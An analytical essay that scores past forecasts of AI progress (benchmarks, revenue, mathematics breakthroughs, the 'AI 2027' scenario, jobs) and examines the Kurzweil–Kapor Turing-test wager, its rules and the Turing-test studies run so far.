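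But the result looks more surprising beside what Epoch AI had forecast before the contest. It gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver medal. It gave only 5% to a language model finding a creative solution or solving either the third or the sixth problem, which are normally the hardest. Two models then solved five problems each, including the third. By its wording, the 5% forecast came true, though Epoch AI could fairly reply that the third problem was unusually easy for its position. (It had also given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, but Google entered Gemini instead.)

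The 2026 scores suggest that Epoch AI was right about the exam but that the medal was still an important warning. Epoch AI claimed only that five fairly easy problems and one extremely hard one couldn't measure ability at the levels in between, and later results don't contradict that. But within a year AI had solved every problem on an exam on which about 1% of contestants got full marks. Reliability was also a bigger advance than it may have sounded, because a single wrong step invalidates a long proof.

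Others were firmer about what the gold did not mean. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's prediction that AI would match world-class mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), found the gold immensely impressive but thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years, though he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

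## Forecasts made in 2025 for 2025 and 2026, and the advance in research mathematics

Litt's doubt about the Riemann hypothesis, from July 2025, held up for sixteen months, until a mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. Most forecasts from 2025 concerned more ordinary things, such as test scores and company revenue a year or two ahead. There are more of them than in earlier years, and many have already come due.

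### What the LEAP panel expected

A large share of these forecasts comes from LEAP, the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel began with 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. LEAP's forecasts are easier to score than ESPAI's because its panelists often predict a number for a fixed date, whereas ESPAI respondents mostly predict when AI will reach a milestone.

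One early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In the main set, a quarter of the problems are at the level of an Olympiad or a very good undergraduate, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist in the right field. The table shows the panel's median forecasts for this and other questions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
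|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | — | — | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | — | — | at least 33% |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
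| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | — | $90 billion | — | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 were reasonably good. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, and the best score was 40.7%. The longer-range forecasts were much too low. The typical expert also gave a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

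In between, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A faulty answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the jump. Forecasters in 2025 couldn't have known how much these errors were lowering scores.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and recalls forecasting 32% for the end of 2026, which he describes as more bullish than most. Part of this is probably a mistake. LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the experts' median forecasts imply more than 40% for the end of 2026. If Todd's 32% was for the end of 2025, it was slightly above the median and about nine percentage points too low. If it was for the end of 2026, it was more cautious than the median and very far off.

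A less selective survey predicted the FrontierMath result more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Their median forecast was too high for a test of fixing real software bugs (88%, against a result of 81%) and too low for cybersecurity (62%, against 82%).

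Expecting fast progress didn't guarantee accuracy, though. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from only 15 forecasters was 65.7%, 25 points too high.

### Programming, revenue and driverless cars

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, went out of date fastest. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hardest set to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

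A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Since each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, a little luck can change the score substantially. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. Both five and eight are more than the roughly two problems that experts had expected AI to solve by the end of 2026.

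The question about software tasks uses a measure from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a range of tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human time, for an AI to succeed 80% of the time. When the panel forecast this "time horizon" in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this nearly matched what experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought that was on track.

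Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks like METR's favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. In OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, Naam found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on such benchmarks. At OpenAI, the 80% time horizon for real work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results implied. The LEAP forecasts were about the benchmark, so these findings don't make them any better. But they do mean that a forecaster could underestimate the benchmark without underestimating AI's usefulness at work by the same amount.

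AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. The AI Digest forecasters put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI found that this explained only part of the miss, because even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. Todd's median forecast the following year, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

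An inaccurate starting figure also makes one LEAP result look worse than it was. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. The Institute had shown them a 2024 figure of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to about 4.1%. The panelists' forecast for 2025 was therefore too low even though they had expected use to double, and it actually grew by only about 40%.

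Experts may also have been too optimistic about driverless cars. They expected them to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while superforecasters expected 2%. The Institute estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. Even if driverless trips have increased fivefold since then, the share would be only about 1.4%, so the superforecasters look closer.

Todd audited these and other forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. For his own formal forecasts, three results fell within his stated ranges and two were well above them. He had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

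His conclusion is well supported for benchmarks and revenue, but unresolved-question bias skews the evidence towards it, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or later. Todd's own revenue forecast, for example, might still turn out too high.

### Famous open problems

In December 2024 the median researcher in ESPAI expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 people had solved only one.

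The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher, and another quarter put it at 10% or lower.

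Several of the more pessimistic panelists thought these problems needed new concepts that language models could not supply. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". Others pointed out that Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. The optimists replied that mathematics suits AI because a computer can often check the answer, which gives a model something to learn from.

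AI results on well-known problems followed within a year:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** Given a number of points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? For almost 80 years mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a grid were essentially the best possible. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a new family of arrangements that did better, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* (2026).
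- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** These equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that it can, in a finite time. OpenAI released the proof both in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company's mathematicians had directed a group of 10,000 AI agents.
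- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture of 1859 says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed that it was correct, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported.

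The ESPAI forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, an even larger error than the 2016 survey's forecast for the Putnam contest. If the LEAP question resolves "yes" by the end of 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10% will have a squared error of 0.81, and Todd's forecast of 7% will have a squared error of 0.86.

The formal answer for 2027 could still be "no." The LEAP question requires a credible report from Clay that someone has found a solution, though Clay need not award the money. If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance" but has not decided whether it qualifies for the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted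 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Clay's report came too late, a forecaster who wrongly thought AI couldn't do the mathematics would still score well.

Panelists had a strong hint from Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and that people would see this within a year or a year and a half. A later report identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Many panelists with high forecasts mentioned this hint, while others dismissed it as company promotion. The proof came from OpenAI rather than DeepMind, 20 months after Hassabis's remark.

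Forecasters were slow to adjust even after that proof. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. Yet a week before Alpöge announced the full result, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on grade-school problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12. Models then improved much faster than those researchers had expected.

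The pessimists were partly right about how AI would work. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had already tried but failed to combine. The Riemann proof is harder to explain this way. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. A person chose the problem and the starting direction, but the model contributed much more than routine calculation.

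Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few forecasts that held up. He predicted that AI would match world-class mathematicians within a year of July 2025, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". By that deadline AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem about two months after the deadline, which still counts as on time under the one-fifth rule. Schmidt's forecast is a success if "match" means proving very hard theorems. It is harder to judge if "match" also means choosing good questions and explaining the answers to other people. The mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Marcus was wrong to dismiss the forecast under either meaning.

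### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. In it, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better agents, and by the end of 2027 the agents far surpass people. The scenario includes many numbers, so the group could compare it with what happened.

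*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each comparison as a pace. A pace of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its pace was roughly a third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

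Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged the results within and across categories. This gave a pace of about 65% in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%. The February average would already have been 75% if they had counted every prediction equally.

A pace can be turned into new dates by dividing the time the scenario allowed by the pace. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, and ends 2.75 years after publication:

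- At 65%, these become 1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years and 2.75 / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.
- At 75%, they become about 2.3 and 3.7 years, so it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

This assumes the pace stays the same. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

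Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well. In the scenario, personal-assistant agents struggled to attract users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) similarly found that web browsers with built-in agents and a scheme for shopping through ChatGPT had disappointing results, while agents for research and coding improved enormously.

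The scenario described the path the forecasters thought most likely, and the most likely date can be much earlier than the median, so a pace of 65% or 75% does not measure how wrong their median forecasts were. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A detailed scenario is also unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

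### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues had moved their dates later by early 2026, but in November they made them sharply earlier, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

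They expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates for the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but the extrapolations aren't independent, because several rely on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures.

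Outsiders can't check much of that report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". A sceptic quoted in the same article thought too much was missing. Cotra, who works at METR and worries about rapid progress, also called for much more evidence.

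In spring 2026, by contrast, LEAP's experts gave a median date for AGI of 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. They defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Neither group's record shows which is right about AGI, because the panel's benchmark forecasts have mostly been too slow and "AI 2027" was too fast on most of its numbers for 2025.

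### Company leaders' deadlines

Company leaders often set closer dates than independent forecasters, and they rarely attach probabilities. The table judges five of their statements by their wording.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will increasingly likely be smarter than any single human | December 2024 | End of 2025 | Leading systems still invented facts and learned poorly from experience | Missed |
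| Sam Altman, OpenAI: the first AI agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Programmers adopted coding agents, but most other agents found few users | Partly right |
| Demis Hassabis: DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium Prize problem | January 2025 | January to July 2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | Missed for DeepMind, on time for AI |
| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Nearly all of Anthropic's code by January 2026 | Missed for all code |
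| Dario Amodei: AI will do most software engineering from start to finish | January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet settled | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger counts Musk's and Altman's statements, and Amodei's first, as misses. That seems right for Musk but harsh on Altman. Anthropic's Claude Code was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so people were paying to use at least one kind of agent. However, Altman had said only that agents "may" arrive, which makes his forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

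Amodei's forecast about code did not come true for all code by its deadline, but it came true at Anthropic within ten months. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's later forecast about software engineering is broader, because engineers also have to decide what to build, test it and keep it running. Naam's evidence about messy real work gives some reason to doubt that this later forecast will come true by January.

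Todd suggests that when a company leader says six months, we should expect six to 18. The rule works for Anthropic's own code, and for Hassabis's forecast if another company's proof counts. Schmidt's one-year forecast needed hardly any correction. But the rule is very lenient, because it allows a forecast to take three times as long as promised, which would give Musk's and Altman's forecasts until late 2027.

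The rule would also have failed badly for driverless cars. Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. The rule would have extended that deadline to about April 2024, and they still had not arrived by then. The rule may therefore reflect a period of unusually fast progress in software rather than a lasting habit of company leaders.

### Employment

Forecasters have been more accurate about jobs so far. In 2025 LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%. None of the groups expected large losses in manual or service work.

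Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. In October 2026 he found that AI still had not greatly affected overall employment or GDP. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

Employment has changed little, as the experts expected, but their success is less impressive because they made that forecast for much weaker AI. They expected AI to score about 55% on FrontierMath at the end of 2027, and it reached 94% more than a year before then. If employers are slow to use what AI can already do, the larger effects may come later.

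## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager on the Turing test, due in 2029

The first bet on the Long Bets register concerns the Turing test and has three years left to run. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is which. Turing also made the earliest forecasts of when a machine would pass, giving two dates half a century apart.

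### Turing's two forecasts

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He thought a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, could fill that storage.

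Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the 70% figure belongs only to Turing's forecast for about 2000. Later writers often treat it as the pass mark, but for the test itself, Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman.

Turing's forecast was for fifty years ahead, so a machine that met it between 1990 and 2010 would have been on time, but none did. The first serious claim came in 2014, and convincing results came only in the mid-2020s. Turing was right to expect computers with about a billion bits of memory, which ordinary home computers had by 2000. But LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that have since passed a short test, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they need about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected.

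Turing was much more cautious about a harder test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing answered at least 100 years (2052 or later). The Kurzweil–Kapor wager is much closer to this unrestricted test than to five minutes with an average judge. If a machine passes by 2029, it will be at least 23 years ahead of Turing's second date, which counts as early under the one-fifth rule.

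### The case for each side

Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against Ray Kurzweil in 2002. According to Kapor and Kurzweil, the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that a computer could not talk convincingly about being human because it has no body, senses or feelings. He wrote that people's emotions shape what they are able to think, and that their physical surroundings shape everything they experience. He thought a clever judge could expose a machine by asking about such things. Kapor could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as IBM's Watson did in 2011, because the game depends on recalling facts.

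Kapor also argued that a machine could not learn enough about human life by reading, because people learn most of what they know about physical and emotional experience by living and never write it down. Even a computer that had read a whole library, he argued, would have gaps that a judge could find. He added that AI researchers had a long record of overoptimism, citing the companies that failed in the 1980s after promising software as good as human experts.

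Kurzweil based his case on expected advances in computing power and software. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second. He expected conventional chips to reach this before 2020. He thought engineers would develop the software by working out how the brain works. Scientists had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years.

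Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*. He accepted that most experience is not book learning, but thought machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people. He also accepted that the test is harder for a machine than for a person, because the machine has to invent a life story and keep it consistent for hours, while a person can remember their own. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, and said that was what he was betting on.

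Kurzweil was right about computing power, since the fastest supercomputers passed his figure by 2013, but wrong about the software. Nobody has sent scanners through the brain's capillaries, and the machines that now come closest to passing are language models, which learned mainly from text, a method Kapor had said would fail. Kurzweil could therefore win the wager having predicted the date well but the method wrongly, as Hsu did for Go.

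### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil says 86% of his predictions come true, according to РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). The figure comes from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009. He counted 127 as correct or essentially correct, including some that came true a year or two late.

Other people have rated his predictions much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged about half of those for 2009 to be right and half wrong, and more than half of those for 2019 to be clearly false. Part of the disagreement probably comes from his wording. If Kurzweil predicted that people would use some device without specifying how many, a generous judge could mark the prediction correct because a single such product was on sale.

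Kurzweil's chess forecast was accurate, but he has changed his date for the Turing test. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 he predicted a machine would pass around 2020. By 1999 he had settled on 2029. He recalls that about 1,000 people met at Stanford to discuss the new date and expected a machine to pass in 100 years, not 30. He has kept to 2029 since then and now thinks it may be too cautious, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google*.

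Whether the 1990 forecast has come true depends on which test Kurzweil meant. The forecast looked 30 years ahead, which gives it a six-year margin that runs to the end of 2026. A machine passed a five-minute test within that margin, but none has passed a test like the wager's. The 1999 forecast has the same margin, so a pass by 2035 would count as on time. If a machine first passes in 2032, Kurzweil will have lost the wager even though his forecast was on time.

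### How the test will work

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules, which, unlike Marcus's challenge to Musk, include a procedure for choosing the judges. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member.

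The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge has a two-hour text conversation with each of the four candidates, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may lie about their lives. The judges may not use machine intelligence to help them, so they can't run the replies through software that detects AI writing.

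The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

In the invented example below, each judge also names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine.

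| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Judges A and B both mistake Foil 3 for the machine, and only Judge C correctly identifies the computer, so the computer meets the first condition. Its median rank of 2 equals Foil 2's and beats Foil 3's, so it also meets the second condition and passes. If Judge A had given the computer a rank of 2 and Foil 2 a rank of 3, the computer would still have fooled two judges, but Foil 2's median would have risen to 3. The computer would then have failed because it matched or beat only one foil.

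This whole procedure is one trial, and a session consists of at least three. The general rules do not say how many trials the computer must pass, which turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose a computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and that each judge again names the lowest-ranked one as the machine:

- The computer has a 1/2 chance of a median rank of 3 or 4. It then always passes, because at most one foil can have a higher median.
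- It has a 1/16 chance of passing with a median of 2, which requires an unusual pattern like the one in the table.
- It can't pass with a median of 1, because every foil would then have a higher one.

Its chance of passing a single trial is therefore 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56%. If the computer needs to pass only one trial out of three, its chance is about 92%. If it needs two, the chance is 59%, and if it needs all three, 18%. Kurzweil's chance of winning the bet with a machine that nobody could tell from a person therefore depends heavily on how many trials it must pass. The committee is supposed to write more detailed rules and could settle this in advance.

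The deadline is clearer. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

### The tests that researchers have run

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had persuaded about a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, just enough to meet Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could excuse its odd English and ignorance. When the Long Now Foundation asked whether this was rigorous enough to settle the wager, Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil agreed. He published his own conversation with the chatbot, found it lacking, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

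Language models did much better. In an early game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. When the partner was a model, they recognised it only 60% of the time. In two-party tests like this one, the judge has nobody to compare the partner with. When judges talked to both a person and a model, they identified the models of the time in more than 90% of games.

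That changed with a study released as a preprint in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. The judges, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, also took turns as the human competitor. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which judges picked in 23% of its games.

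The models reached these scores only after Jones and Bergen told them to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% when the researchers told it only to convince the judge that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

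Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human in 59% of games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that it is unclear whether the different model or the extra time lowered the score. LLaMa is a better comparison because it was tested in both versions. Among paid online participants, the only judges in the longer version, it scored 65% after five minutes and 56% after 15. The drop suggests that more time helps judges, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

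The longest games so far took place in Finland in May 2026, with no time limit, and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were undecided.

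Many judges looked for colloquial Finnish as a sign of a real person. They relied on it in 23 rounds and were right in only two, because the model was usually the one using it.

This result is weaker than the length of the games suggests. Each participant answered another judge's questions while asking their own, and the typical judge asked only five. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that it could match the length. With so few judges, the true success rate among those who decided could be from about 35% to 67%.

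Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in conversations of up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real person 13 times, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. In one respect, this system's task was harder than that of the wager's computer, which won't have to imitate anyone in particular because the wager's judges will be strangers to all the candidates.

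The table compares the main tests with the wager's terms.

| Test | Machine | Time | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 5 minutes | About 30 | Fooled about a third |
| Jones and Bergen, short version | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes for two conversations | Students and paid online participants | Picked as the human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, long version | GPT-5 | 15 minutes for two conversations | Paid online participants | Picked as the human in 59% of games |
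| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 36 volunteers | 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | A system imitating one person | Up to 10 minutes | 20 friends and colleagues | 13 right, 7 wrong |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Any computer | 2 hours for each conversation | Three, chosen by the committee | Not yet held |

All of these tests were much shorter than the wager's two hours of close questioning, and none used judges chosen for their skill at exposing machines. Jones and Bergen suggest both for future research. The wager doesn't require expert judges, since the committee need only use its "best judgment" in choosing them, but Kapor or his representative will presumably want them.

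*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the format of earlier experiments, in which players had to take turns and keep their messages short. It also argues that a perfect imitation should score 50%, so a machine that judges pick as the human more often than the real person is not behaving exactly like a person. This argument hardly matters for the wager, because its rules reward a computer for a high rank and have no penalty for seeming too human.

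### What the tests say about Kapor's argument

Kapor expected questions about bodily and emotional experience to expose a machine. In Jones and Bergen's study, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. They suggest that the models were trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Written accounts apparently cover more of human experience than Kapor thought, or at least enough for a machine to convince a stranger for a few minutes.

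The Finnish results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, did slightly better than chance, while those who looked for evidence of a body in a physical place did not.

Kapor's best support comes from a test among rock climbers, which Segersven published with a colleague in 2025. The model got the facts and the slang right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. The judges were climbers themselves, so they could compare the answers with their own experience. To test Kapor's argument fairly, a committee could choose judges and foils who share a similar experience, such as nursing or playing in an orchestra, but have never met.

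### The odds

Forecasts of who will win differ widely between the two main forecasting sites. The table gives the latest available figures for each question.

| Question | Site | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI complete the wager's test before 2030? | Metaculus | October 2025 | 85% |
| Will an AI complete the wager's test before 2030? | Manifold | November 2025 | 55% |
| Will an AI pass the Long Bets version by the end of 2029? | Manifold | November 2025 | 52% |
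| Will Kurzweil win the bet? | Manifold | July 2025 | 60% |
| When will an AI pass a long, informed, adversarial test? | Metaculus | October 2025 | Median of 10 May 2029 |

The resolution criteria may explain some of the gap, but they can't explain most of it. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so a machine that could pass but never takes the test would not count. But Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists a copy of the question Barnett wrote for Metaculus, with the same title, and traders put it 30 percentage points lower.

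Incentives may explain more. Metaculus users state a probability and earn points for accuracy, while Manifold users have to commit play money until the question resolves. A trader who agreed with Metaculus in November 2025 could have bought at 55 and expected a gain of about 55% by the end of 2029, or roughly 11% a year. Traders who can earn a higher return on questions that resolve next month have little reason to correct the price.

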